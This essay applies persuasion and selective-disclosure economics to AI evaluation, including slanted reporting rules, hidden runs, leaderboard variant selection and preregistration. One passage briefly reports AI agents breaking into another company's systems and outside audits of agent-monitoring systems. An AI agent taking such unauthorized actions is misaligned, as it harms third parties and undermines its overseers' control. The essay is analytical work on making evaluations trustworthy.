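A constant gap means the evaluator wants the same exaggeration for every agent. A firm with a stake in an agent's success might instead want to exaggerate more for a weak agent than for a strong one. We can model this by making the evaluator's ideal action αθ + c, where α is how far the ideal action moves when θ, the true value, rises by one point. Theorem 5 covers the case where α = 1 and c = Δ.

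Kamenica and Gentzkow solve this case in an example about lobbying. A politician wants the policy that is best for society, and a lobbyist wants a policy partway between that and a fixed target of its own. The lobbyist decides what study to commission, and the politician sees the result. Translated to evaluation, the gap between the developer's action and the evaluator's ideal is

a − αθ − c = (1 − α)a + α(a − θ) − c.

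Because a is the developer's posterior mean, it is uncorrelated with the developer's error, a − θ. The evaluator's expected loss is therefore (1 − α)² times the variance of a, plus α² times the developer's loss, plus a constant. The developer's loss equals the prior variance minus the variance of a. Substituting this in gives

evaluator's loss = constant + (1 − 2α) × variance of the developer's estimate.

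A more informative report makes the developer's estimate vary more. If α is above 1/2, that variation lowers the evaluator's loss, so it wants to reveal everything it can. If α is below 1/2, it wants to reveal nothing, and at exactly 1/2 it doesn't care how much it reveals.

For example, suppose an agent's true solve rate is equally likely to be 20% or 30%, and the evaluator's fixed target is 40%. With α = 0.8, the evaluator would like the developer to act on 24 for the weaker agent and 32 for the stronger one. Its expected squared loss is 10 if the developer learns the truth and 25 if the developer learns nothing and acts on 25. With α = 0.2, the ideal actions are 36 and 38, and the expected loss is 160 if the developer learns the truth and 145 if the developer learns nothing. This evaluator wants almost the same action for both agents, so it prefers that the developer's action not vary,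 even though 25 is far below both ideal actions.

Moving the fixed target from 40% to 60% would raise the evaluator's losses without changing which report it prefers. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the loss from a distant target a sunk cost. They also note that full disclosure remains best when α is above 1, as it would be if the evaluator wanted the developer to overreact to differences between agents. So the developer should worry more about whether the evaluator's wishes depend on the facts than about how far those wishes are from its own.

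With three runs, uniform noise and a developer with a wide prior, an evaluator with α below 1/2 would rather send a random run than the middle one, and would rather send the middle run than use the best biased rule. It prefers the unbiased rules because the developer learns less from them, so choosing an unbiased rule isn't a sign of good intentions here.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist never commissions a slanted study, because it does best with either a fully revealing study or none. They note, however, that industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. They suggest this may be because the audience isn't fully rational, the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards, or the lobbyist's payoffs have a different shape. A yes-or-no decision is enough to change the shape of the payoffs.

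### A release decision

Suppose a developer gains p − 0.6 if it releases an agent whose true pass rate on a safety task is p, and gains nothing if it doesn't. It will therefore release the agent only if the expected pass rate is at least 0.6. Before any evaluation, the developer considers every pass rate equally likely, so its estimate is 0.5 and it would not release the agent. The evaluator will make three runs and wants the agent released whatever its pass rate. It may send only "yes" or "no", under a rule that it announces in advance.

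The four possible pass counts are again equally likely, with estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If "yes" means that at least one run passed, the developer's estimate after a "yes" is the average of the last three, (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6, which is just enough for a release. The developer releases the agent 75% of the time, for an average gain of 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.

| What the developer receives | Chance of release | Developer's average gain |
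|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 |
| Whether at least one run passed | 75% | 0 |
| One run picked at random | 50% | 0.033 |
| Whether a majority passed | 50% | 0.050 |
| The number of passes | 50% | 0.050 |

The table is a worked example, not a published result. The evaluator can't do better than 75%, because saying "yes" even occasionally after three failures would pull the developer's estimate below 0.6. So it commits to reporting whether at least one run passed. Measured by squared error, the developer learns slightly more about the pass rate from this report than from the result of a random run. But the report is worth nothing for the decision, because the developer's gains when the agent passed all three runs exactly offset its losses when the agent passed only one.

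The example follows Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis of a firm that decides how long a product trial to offer. The firm's best trial separates customers who are sure the product isn't for them from customers who are only just willing to buy, and it leaves the buyers with no surplus. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some people not to buy a certain car because this makes his recommendation more persuasive to everyone else. The evaluator's "no" after three failures likewise makes its "yes" in other cases more persuasive.

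More runs would help the evaluator without helping the developer. If the evaluator had enough runs to know p exactly, it could say "yes" whenever p was above 0.2, since pass rates between 0.2 and 1 average 0.6. The developer would then release the agent 80% of the time. It would still gain nothing on average, whereas it would gain 0.08 if it knew p itself.

Zero is also the least the developer can expect. A developer that updates correctly can always act as it would have without the report, so a committed evaluator's report cannot make the developer worse off on average. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) extends this guarantee to receivers whose updating has a linear bias.

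Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent, as the developer is at exactly 0.6, does what the sender wants, but the result hardly depends on this assumption. If the developer required 0.61 and its gain from release were p − 0.61, the evaluator could say "yes" after two or three passes and in six-sevenths of the cases with one pass. The developer's estimate after a "yes" would be exactly 0.61, so the developer would release the agent 71% of the time and again gain nothing.

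The size of the disagreement now matters, unlike in Theorem 5. Suppose the evaluator also suffers from bad releases, but is less cautious than the developer and wants a release whenever the expected pass rate is above 0.5. Two passes are enough for both parties and one is too few for both, so the evaluator commits to the majority report and the developer gets its full 0.05. Only an evaluator that wants a release after a single pass, when the expected pass rate is 0.4, would choose "at least one passed".

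Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general way to see why the cases differ, by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's beliefs. Where the curve bends upward, the sender gains from spreading those beliefs out, which requires information. Where it bends downward, the sender gains from keeping them together. With squared error and a constant gap, the evaluator's payoff bends upward everywhere. In the release decision, the payoff is one if the estimate is at least 0.6 and zero otherwise, so the evaluator wants as many results as possible to lead to an estimate of 0.6 and gains nothing from a higher one.

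### How the developer can respond

The developer in the release example does badly because the evaluator knows its threshold and chooses the rule. Changing either fact helps.

Suppose the evaluator thinks the developer's threshold is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7. "At least one passed" leads to an estimate of 0.6 three-quarters of the time, but the developer would then release the agent only if its threshold is 0.6, so the chance of release is 37.5%. The majority report leads to an estimate of 0.7 half the time, which meets either threshold, so the chance of release is 50%. The evaluator therefore switches to the majority report, and a developer whose threshold is 0.6 gains 0.05 instead of nothing. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver's private information smooths the sender's payoff, so the sender can no longer count on leaving the receiver exactly indifferent.

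A developer can also make its own commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if both parties can bind themselves and the sender has a worst possible outcome, the receiver can threaten that outcome unless it gets full information. Here the developer would announce that it won't release any agent without seeing the number of passes. The evaluator would rather have a 50% chance of release than none, so it sends the number. Carrying out the threat wouldn't hurt the developer in this example, because releasing after "at least one passed" is worth nothing to it.

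In many release decisions, the evaluator's payoff is probably closer to the step than to the smooth curve, although this is an inference. If a firm gets repeat business only when the agent ships, its payoff jumps at the developer's threshold. But a team whose scores guide the next round of training may care about every point of error, and Theorem 5 describes its position better.

### Fixing the bias in advance

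The developer could also let the evaluator choose its rule from a restricted set. Spiess (2025) studies this approach for experiments in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*. A designer, such as a journal or a drug regulator, wants an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect. An investigator knows more about the experiment but may want a large effect, perhaps because it is easier to publish. The designer limits which estimators the investigator may use, and the investigator must commit to one before seeing the data.

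In the evaluator's case, let R be the reported number, b the rule's bias, θ the true value and t the number that the evaluator would like to report. The evaluator's expected squared distance from its target is

E[(R − t)²] = variance of R + (θ + b − t)².

If the evaluator controls b, it can reduce the second term by pushing its reports toward t. Once someone else has fixed b, the evaluator can't change the second term, so it can only minimize the variance, which is what the developer wants. This argument works for any fixed b, whether or not it is zero.

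Suppose an agent's true solve rate is 24%, the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 points, and the evaluator would like to report 30%. With no restriction, it would report 30% every time. If it has to use an unbiased rule, reporting one random run gives it an expected loss of 2.25 + 36 = 38.25, while reporting the average of three runs gives 0.75 + 36 = 36.75, so it prefers the average.

By fixing the bias, the developer gives up a way to reduce error. Pulling a noisy score toward what the evaluator already expected would often lower the mean squared error, but an evaluator free to do that might pull the score toward what it wants instead. Spiess (2017), an earlier version with the full proofs, shows that when the developer plans for the worst kind of evaluator, no rule does better than fixing the bias. Zero bias suits a developer who knows little about the likely effect, but one who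 knows a lot may fix it at another value.

An unbiased estimator can still draw on the investigator's knowledge. Spiess gives the example of a worker who would earn $1,190 after job training and $1,080 without it, so the true effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets training. The simplest unbiased estimate is $2,380 if the worker is trained and −$2,160 if not, with a standard error of $2,270. If the investigator first subtracts a forecast of $1,100, made without looking at this worker's result, the two possible estimates become $180 and $40. They still average $110, but the standard error falls to $70. An investigator who wants to report a large effect has the same reason to make a good forecast as one who wants to report the truth.

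For a report of one run out of three, Spiess's argument and Proposition 5 can be combined, although neither source does so. If the noise is uniform within 5 points and the developer insists on zero bias, the evaluator sends the middle run and the developer's loss is 5. If the developer instead demands a bias of exactly 2.28 points and then subtracts it, even an evaluator with a target of its own will choose the best biased rule, and the loss is 3.56. The developer gets a more accurate report with the same protection as under zero bias. However, the developer must know the shape of the noise to choose the required bias, which would be zero if the noise were normal.

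In the release example, an evaluator required to give an unbiased "yes" or "no" can only report the result of a run picked at random. The developer then gains 0.033 on average, compared with nothing when the evaluator chooses its rule freely. Requiring the majority report, which is biased, would give the developer 0.05. Requiring unbiasedness is therefore a useful safeguard when the developer doesn't know which rule to ask for, but naming the right rule can gain it more.

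Holding the bias fixed works only if the evaluator wants its estimate to be close to some number. Spiess points out that it can backfire when an investigator hopes to find no effect, as in a robustness check, and so prefers a noisy estimate that makes the hypothesis of no effect harder to reject. An evaluator might similarly want to show that a new safeguard hasn't hurt an agent's coding score. If the safeguard really lowers the score by two points, a standard test at the 5% level detects the drop about 52% of the time when the standard error is one point, but only 17% of the time when it is two points. Both estimates can be unbiased, so the developer should also set a minimum precision.

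### Why a persuader might choose one case over an average

An evaluator that could report an average may still prefer to show one striking result. Bardhi and Bobkova (2026), in *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, ask when this is the better way to persuade. In their model, a policy advocate tries to persuade skeptical citizens, each of whom cares about how the policy would affect people like themselves. Every citizen responds more strongly to a statistic, which they call the umbrella effect. But an anecdote varies more, so it is more likely to be very favorable, which they call the wild-card effect. The anecdote is more persuasive when the advocate needs the support of a sufficiently narrow group.

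An invented example shows how this could apply to an AI agent. Four teams in a company are each considering a new agent. Its advantage over a team's current tool follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the advantages for any two teams have a correlation of 0.2. A team adopts the agent if it expects an advantage of at least 0.5. The evaluator must decide in advance whether to publish the exact result for one team or the average for all four.

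If the evaluator publishes one team's result, that team adopts the agent 31% of the time. The other three respond to the result only a fifth as strongly, so they adopt the agent less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator publishes the average, whose standard deviation is 0.63, all four teams adopt the agent 21% of the time. An evaluator that needs only one customer therefore publishes the single result, and one that needs two or more publishes the average. Neither choice deceives the teams, because they know which figure the evaluator decided to publish, and the evaluator publishes that figure however it turns out.

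Bardhi and Bobkova find that an advocate who can also choose how many people to average over does best with a local statistic. This statistic covers more people than the smallest group whose support the advocate needs, but as that group shrinks, the statistic becomes almost an anecdote.

*The Power of Anecdotes*, also by Bardhi and Bobkova, deals with which single case a persuader should pick. The persuader weighs a case's reach, meaning how closely it correlates with other cases, against its rarity, meaning how surprising good news about it would be. In the supplemental appendix, Bardhi and Bobkova give the formula for how one success changes beliefs. For two pass-or-fail tasks j and k, with pass probabilities pⱼ and pₖ and a correlation of c, a pass on task j raises the estimate for task k from pₖ to

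pₖ + c × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ).

The last factor, the rarity, equals 1 for a task the agent has an even chance of passing and 3 for a task it has a 10% chance of passing.

Suppose the developer cares about a task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing, and the evaluator can demonstrate the agent on either an easy task (a 50% chance of passing) or a hard one (10%). Each has a correlation of 0.2 with the task the developer cares about. A pass on the easy task raises the developer's estimate to 0.6, and a pass on the hard task raises it to 0.8. If the developer needs an estimate of 0.6 to buy the agent, a pass on either task would be enough, so the evaluator should demonstrate the easy one, which the agent is more likely to pass. If the developer needs 0.7, only a pass on the hard task would be enough, so the evaluator should demonstrate that one even though the agent will fail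 it nine times out of ten. This follows the procedure Bardhi and Bobkova describe, in which the evaluator finds the cases that would be persuasive enough if they went well, then chooses the one most likely to go well.

In this example, the two demonstrations are equally informative, since each reduces the developer's expected squared error by 0.01. The hard task matches the other because its rare successes change the estimate a lot, while its frequent failures barely change it. An evaluator with the payoff in Theorem 5 would be indifferent between the demonstrations, but one that wants a sale clearly prefers one of them. Bardhi and Bobkova find that, in general, the case that is best for the sender, the case the receiver would prefer and the most informative case can be very different.

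## When the evaluator cannot be held to its rule

An evaluator that has promised to use a biased rule can have a reason to break the promise once it sees its scores. Suppose runs are again uniform within 5 points of an agent's true solve rate. The evaluator has promised to send the run closest to 2.28 points above the midpoint, and the developer subtracts 2.28 from the score it receives. But the evaluator wants the developer to overrate the agent by one point. Its runs score 20, 25.5 and 28, so the midpoint is 24 and it wants the developer to act on 25. If it keeps its promise, it sends 25.5 and the developer acts on 23.22. If it sends 28 instead, the developer acts on 25.72, which is much closer to 25. The developer cannot detect the broken promise, because 28 is the score of a real run.

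A committed evaluator would use the same rule whatever its interest gap. Without commitment, the gap determines the rule.

### The equilibrium condition

Haghtalab and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which the developer correctly anticipates the evaluator's rule and the evaluator has no reason to change it. Suppose the developer subtracts β from whatever it receives. The evaluator's best estimate is M, and it wants the developer to act on M + Δ, so it sends the run closest to M + Δ + β. In other words, it uses a targeting rule with offset r = Δ + β. The developer's correction is right only if β is the actual bias of that rule, which gives the condition in Theorem 3:

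r − β(r) = Δ,

where β(r) is the bias of the targeting rule with offset r.

The evaluator gains nothing on average from inflating its reports, because the developer subtracts the whole bias. But it can't stop inflating them, because a developer that expects inflated reports would underrate the agent if the evaluator sent a representative run.

Suppose the developer at first trusts the evaluator's promise to send the middle run and subtracts nothing from its reports. An evaluator with a gap of one point then aims one point above the midpoint, and its reports are 1.48 points too high on average. When the developer learns to subtract 1.48, the evaluator aims 2.48 points above the midpoint, and its reports are 2.34 points too high on average. After a few more rounds, the evaluator aims 3.48 points above the midpoint, the developer subtracts 2.48, and neither wants to change.

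### What the developer loses with three runs

With three uniform runs and a noise range of width 1, the bias is (1 − u⁴)/4, where u = 1 − 2r, so the condition becomes

u⁴ − 2u + 1 = 4Δ.

The table solves it for runs within 5 points of the true rate. It is a worked example, not a published result.

| Interest gap (points) | Offset | Bias | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 3.62 |
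| 1 | 3.48 | 2.48 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 2.5 or more | 5 or more | 2.50 | 3.75 |

The best committed rule has a loss of 3.56, while an evaluator that always sends the middle run gives the developer a loss of 5. So the developer does better with an evaluator that slants its report than with one that keeps a promise to send the middle run, as long as the developer expects the slant. The worst an evaluator can do, even with a very large gap, is send its highest run every time.

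(If the gap is below about 0.48 points, there are two further equilibria, in which the evaluator aims slightly below the midpoint and the developer adds a little back. The loss in these is between 3.56 and 5.)

The developer doesn't need to know the gap precisely, because the right correction is between 2.42 and 2.50 points for any gap above 0.48 points. The direction of the gap matters far more. A developer that added 2.5 points to the highest run, wrongly thinking the evaluator wanted the agent to look bad, would have a typical error of 5.4 points.

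With normal noise, a smaller disagreement is enough to change which run the evaluator sends. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the evaluator can still usually send the middle run in equilibrium when the gap is at most about 0.2 points. With any larger gap, it nearly always sends the highest run, and the developer's typical error rises slightly, from 1.00 points with a committed evaluator to about 1.1.

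### An ally with few runs or an opponent with many

More runs make the temptation worse. With a hundred runs, one is nearly always very close to the evaluator's target, so the bias almost equals the offset. They can differ by Δ only if the target is far out in the tail, where runs are scarce. The evaluator therefore sends something close to its most extreme run, although it almost certainly has one from which the developer could learn nearly the exact truth. For standard normal noise, the developer's loss is about 0.18 if it receives the highest of a hundred runs and about 0.01 if it receives the run closest to the average.

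Should a developer then prefer an evaluator that shares its aims but has made only a few runs? Haghtalab and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that the answer depends on the tails of the noise. The highest of n normal runs has a variance of approximately

π² / (12 ln n),

which shrinks toward zero, though very slowly. (The paper prints π² ln(n)/3, a slip, since that would grow with n, and the next sentence correctly has the variance going to zero.) An opponent with enough runs therefore always beats an ally with a fixed number, however large the interest gap. It doesn't take many. The middle of an ally's three runs has a variance of 0.449, and the highest of an opponent's ten has a variance of 0.344.

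With Laplace noise, the gap between the highest and second-highest runs stays about the same however many runs there are. If a single run has a variance of 2, the variance of the highest run approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, as the number of runs grows. An ally that has two runs and knows the true value can send the run closer to that value, which has a variance of 0.5. The paper's proof assumes the ally knows the true value, but an ally that has to estimate it from three runs of its own still does well, since the middle of the three has a variance of 0.64. With such noise, a developer should prefer the ally to a sufficiently opposed expert. Haghtalab and colleagues call this preference for like-minded sources "informational homophily".

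The distribution of whole-benchmark scores seems closer to normal than to Laplace. So if a testing firm has made many more runs than anyone else, a developer should probably not dismiss it just because it wants the agent to succeed. To draw this conclusion, the developer needs to know how many runs the firm made.

### Runs the developer doesn't know about

An evaluator can make ten runs and let the developer believe it made three. At $760 per run, seven extra runs of SWE-bench Verified would cost $5,320.

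With uniform noise within 5 points, the highest of ten runs needs a correction of 4.1 points. A developer that subtracts only 2.5 points, the correction for three runs, therefore overrates the agent by 1.6 points on average. Its expected squared error is still lower than if the evaluator had made only three runs (3.2 rather than 3.75), because the highest of ten runs varies less than the highest of three. The error exceeds 5, the figure for reporting the middle run, only if the evaluator makes at least 35 runs.

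Hidden runs harm the company choosing between agents much more. If the new agent's true rate is 22%, a point below the current agent's, the company wrongly switches 39% of the time when the evaluator sends the highest of three runs, and 80% of the time when the evaluator secretly sends the highest of ten. The company would also be less likely to reject a better agent by mistake, but only because it would accept almost any agent. Squared error also rises when the noise is normal. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical error goes from 1.12 points to 1.36.

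A developer who suspects hidden runs can correct for them, but the correction puts honest evaluators at a disadvantage. Suppose half of all evaluators make three runs and half make ten, each reports its highest score, and the developer can't tell them apart. The developer's best correction is to subtract 3.3 points from every report. This underrates agents that had three runs by 0.8 points on average and overrates those that had ten by the same amount.

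In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2023) finds the same pattern when the sender may disclose as many results as it likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good agent passes 75% of tests and a weak one 37.5%. An evaluator with 400 results for the good agent has 300 passes and 100 failures. An evaluator with 800 results for the weak agent has 300 passes and 500 failures, and can delete 400 of the failures to produce an identical set. A developer that receives 300 passes and 100 failures, and considers the two cases equally likely, gives the agent only an even chance of being good. This hurts the evaluator with less data and a good agent, even though it disclosed everything, and helps the one with more data and a weak agent. If the developer knew that every evaluator had 800 results, the deletion would be obvious. Gao shows that the distortion disappears as the receiver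 becomes certain how much data the sender has.

Publicly committing to one evaluation doesn't help if the evaluator can then run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to AI evaluation. A developer rejects an agent if the chance that it is good is below 1/3, deploys it everywhere if the chance is above 2/3, and otherwise runs a pilot. Suppose an announced evaluation leaves the chance at 1/2. The evaluator can then secretly run a decisive test and disclose the result only if it is good. A good agent would go from a pilot to full deployment, and a bad one would keep its pilot. But a developer that suspects a secret test will take the lack of a further result as evidence that the agent is bad, which can leave the evaluator worse off than if it had been unable to run the test. Dai and colleagues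 prove that this problem arises only when the developer doesn't know how many extra tests the evaluator could run. If the developer knows the maximum, the evaluator can run that many and disclose them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

Selection may also get worse when results pass through several people, as when an evaluator reports to a product team that reports to a board. In Antić and Pei (2026), *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, each person adds one result to those they inherited and chooses which to pass on. When messages almost always arrive, people pass on only the most favorable results, because each additional result suggests that another batch of worse ones was left out.

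### Private testing on a leaderboard

On public leaderboards, the company that built a model often acts as the evaluator by choosing which of its results the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Companies could test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

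Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. It was, but a company that picks the higher score exploits that noise. A margin of about 21 points implies a standard error of about 10.7, so the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 21 points too high.

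Meta's 27 variants were presumably not identical, and if they differed in quality, some of the winner's advantage is real. Arena argues that private testing helps companies find the model that really is best. The two sides also disagree about how much picking the top-scoring variant inflates its score. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

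Outsiders usually can't count the hidden variants, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how correlated the variants' scores are. If the correlation is nearly perfect, choosing the best variant adds almost nothing to the score. Without any assumption about correlation, a lead is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 1.64 standard errors for one variant, or about 2.90 for 27. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads between neighboring models on a different leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden variants. For most leaderboard positions, then, hidden selection is a minor problem compared with ordinary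 noise. But one third-place claim that was significant assuming no hidden variants would fail if the model's developer had tried just three.

A team can select favorable results without acting in bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with the same models' scores under a range of prompts. Most published scores were above the median. A team may simply have reported its score with the prompt that worked best during development.

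Choosing the winner with one set of data and scoring it with another avoids selection bias without anyone having to count hidden attempts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, do this for prompts that a program has tuned on benchmark questions. They freeze a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Arena's April 2026 policy, described in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is a simpler version. A model that had private tests keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that distrusts an evaluator's score could similarly pay for one new run, which would be noisy but free of selection bias, however many runs the evaluator hid.

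### What could bind an evaluator

The best biased rule works as the theory describes only if the evaluator fixes the rule in advance, makes a known number of runs and cannot send anything else. Most available tools ensure only some of these conditions.

Evaluators can publicly commit to a rule by registering it before the evaluation, but few do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a pre-registered study, calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Reed and colleagues examined three model reports from spring 2025, and none stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusions, though Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. The documentation template of Reuel and colleagues now includes a question on whether an evaluation's design was registered in a publicly verifiable way.

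Registration can also fail when enforcement is weak. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that were legally required to report their results in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

Code can make a registered rule harder to change. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file before collecting any data, and recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Its program also stopped if it received an answer from the wrong model. An evaluator could put "send the run closest to the midpoint plus 2.28" in such a file, and anyone could check later that the rule hadn't changed. But the hash wouldn't show whether the evaluator had run the whole program four times and kept the best outcome.

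An evaluator can rule out earlier attempts by registering the evaluation before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on March 25, 2026, along with criteria for which future models would count. It used the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and later applied the protocol to five more models. Nobody could have tried the protocol on those models before they existed, but an evaluator could still run it repeatedly after a release.

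To exclude those, someone other than the evaluator has to keep the count. A leaderboard that runs the tests itself already has it. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants at, for example, three per company at a time. In the theory, a known cap would solve much of the problem, because readers could correct for it. Arena does only part of this. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena releases the score. But companies may still test as many private variants as Arena's capacity allows, and Arena sends those results only to them.

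Haghtalab and colleagues write that a newspaper might commit itself to a rule through its reputation, since readers could punish it for breaking the rule. Reputational pressure worked to some extent against Meta in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was a version customized to please voters, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's public statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the matchups, added the public version of the model and tightened its policy. But people could compare that entry with the model Meta released. If an evaluator quietly makes seven extra runs, outsiders have nothing to compare, so breaking its rule doesn't hurt its reputation.

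Outside assessors with access to internal records could find such runs. In March 2026, a member of METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. The heads of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessors, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

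Neither assessment covered how a company selects the scores it reports, and Charnock and colleagues prioritize agent monitoring, security controls and model alignment. But the access they propose includes assessment results and agent logs. An assessor with both could compare the number of runs in the logs with the number in the report.

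## Whether readers correct for a bias they have been told about

The best biased rule beats the middle run only if the developer removes enough of the bias. If the developer removes a share c of a bias β, its loss is

variance of the reported run + (1 − c)² × β².

With three uniform runs and a noise range of width 1, the best biased rule has a variance of 0.0356 and a bias of 0.228. A developer who takes its reports at face value therefore has a loss of 0.0356 + 0.228² ≈ 0.088. The table works through an example using the same formula.

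| Share of the bias removed | Loss, best biased rule | Loss, highest run | Loss, middle run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 25% | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

The developer has to remove about 47% of the bias for the best biased rule to match the middle run, and about 55% for the highest run to match it. If runs land within 5 points of the true solve rate, the full correction is to subtract 2.28 points from the best biased rule's reports, but subtracting anything between 1.08 and 3.48 points still beats the middle run.

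A company that doesn't correct for the bias can make much worse decisions. If its current agent solves 23% of tasks and the new one's true rate is 22%, the company wrongly switches 76% of the time under the best biased rule, compared with 35% under the middle-run rule.

### How much people discount selected evidence

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people adjust when they know someone else has chosen what they see. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one, while balls marked D had the opposite shares. The sender knew the urn's color, drew some balls from it and could show the receiver one of them, or up to three in half of the experiment's six versions. Both knew how many balls the sender had drawn. The receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be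 red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. The 414 participants, all students at Columbia or New York University, each played 30 rounds of one version.

When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and showed one A, they put it at 64%. Receivers understood that an A chosen from 50 balls was weaker evidence, but they didn't discount it enough. Even with the yellow urn, a sender who draws 50 balls gets at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the right guess would have been about 50%.

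Farina and colleagues compared the receivers' guesses with the best possible responses to what the senders actually did. For a ball of a given grade, receivers lowered their guesses by 19 points when the sender had ten balls to choose from instead of one, but they should have lowered them by 29. Receivers made 64% of the right adjustment in this comparison, and 65%, 66% and 80% in the other three of this kind.

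A developer who removed between 64% and 80% of the bias would have a loss of between 0.042 and 0.038 under the best biased rule, still well below 0.050. Applying these percentages to evaluation reports is an inference, and probably an optimistic one, because the receivers also made errors unrelated to selection. Farina and colleagues measured the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the urn's true color. When senders could show three balls, having ten to choose from instead of three made their messages more informative, and would have raised an ideal receiver's correlation from 0.73 to 0.82. The actual receivers' correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

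They gained much more from seeing additional results. With ten balls to choose from, the correlation was 0.26 when the sender could show one and 0.62 when the sender could show three. (With 50 balls it didn't rise at all, since most senders could then find three As in either urn.)

### Telling readers the rule

Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had, but left them to work out how the sender would choose. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues told some participants the selection rule. They ran laboratory elections with 375 participants in the UK. Fifteen people voted in each election, and only seven of them knew how good the two candidates were, so the others had a reason to look at the polls. Each election had five polls, each of four randomly chosen voters.

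In one experiment, voters saw only the two polls most favorable to a particular candidate, and didn't know that anyone had selected them. The candidate's vote share was 16 percentage points higher than when voters saw all five polls. In another experiment, voters learned the selection rule beforehand, and the increase was 6.1 points. Knowing the rule seems to have removed about three-fifths of the effect. Voters in both experiments saw two polls instead of five, so some of the 6.1 points may come from having less information, and the true share may be somewhat higher. Voters saw the real result after every election, but Boukouras and colleagues found only limited evidence that the effects faded over fifteen rounds.

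People can also be skeptical without correcting in the right direction. In *Inference from biased polls*, Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch asked participants to predict other people's choices from a sample of either real choices or hypothetical claims. The claims leaned toward whatever was socially desirable. Participants trusted the claims less but didn't adjust for the direction or size of the bias. A developer who reacted the same way might move every score it distrusted toward the score it expected. If it expected 23% and received 21% under the best biased rule, it would revise the score upward, although the correct adjustment in the model is to subtract 2.28.

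None of these experiments told readers how large a correction to make, which an evaluator could easily do. A line saying "subtract 2.28 points from this score" would be the same whatever the runs showed, so it would reveal nothing more about the results and would stay within the limit of one run per report. Readers would then have to subtract rather than reason statistically, and more of them would probably get it right, though this is a guess.

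### Readers facing a fixed strategy

*Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) comes closer to the commitment that the theory assumes. At the CIRANO research center in Montreal, Degan, Li and Xie tested a simple version of the 2017 model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. A project consisted of two bins, each equally likely to be red (worth 50 points) or blue (worth nothing). The sender privately learned the color of one bin and then chose which bin to show the receiver. The receiver could accept the project or keep a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The sender earned money only if the receiver accepted.

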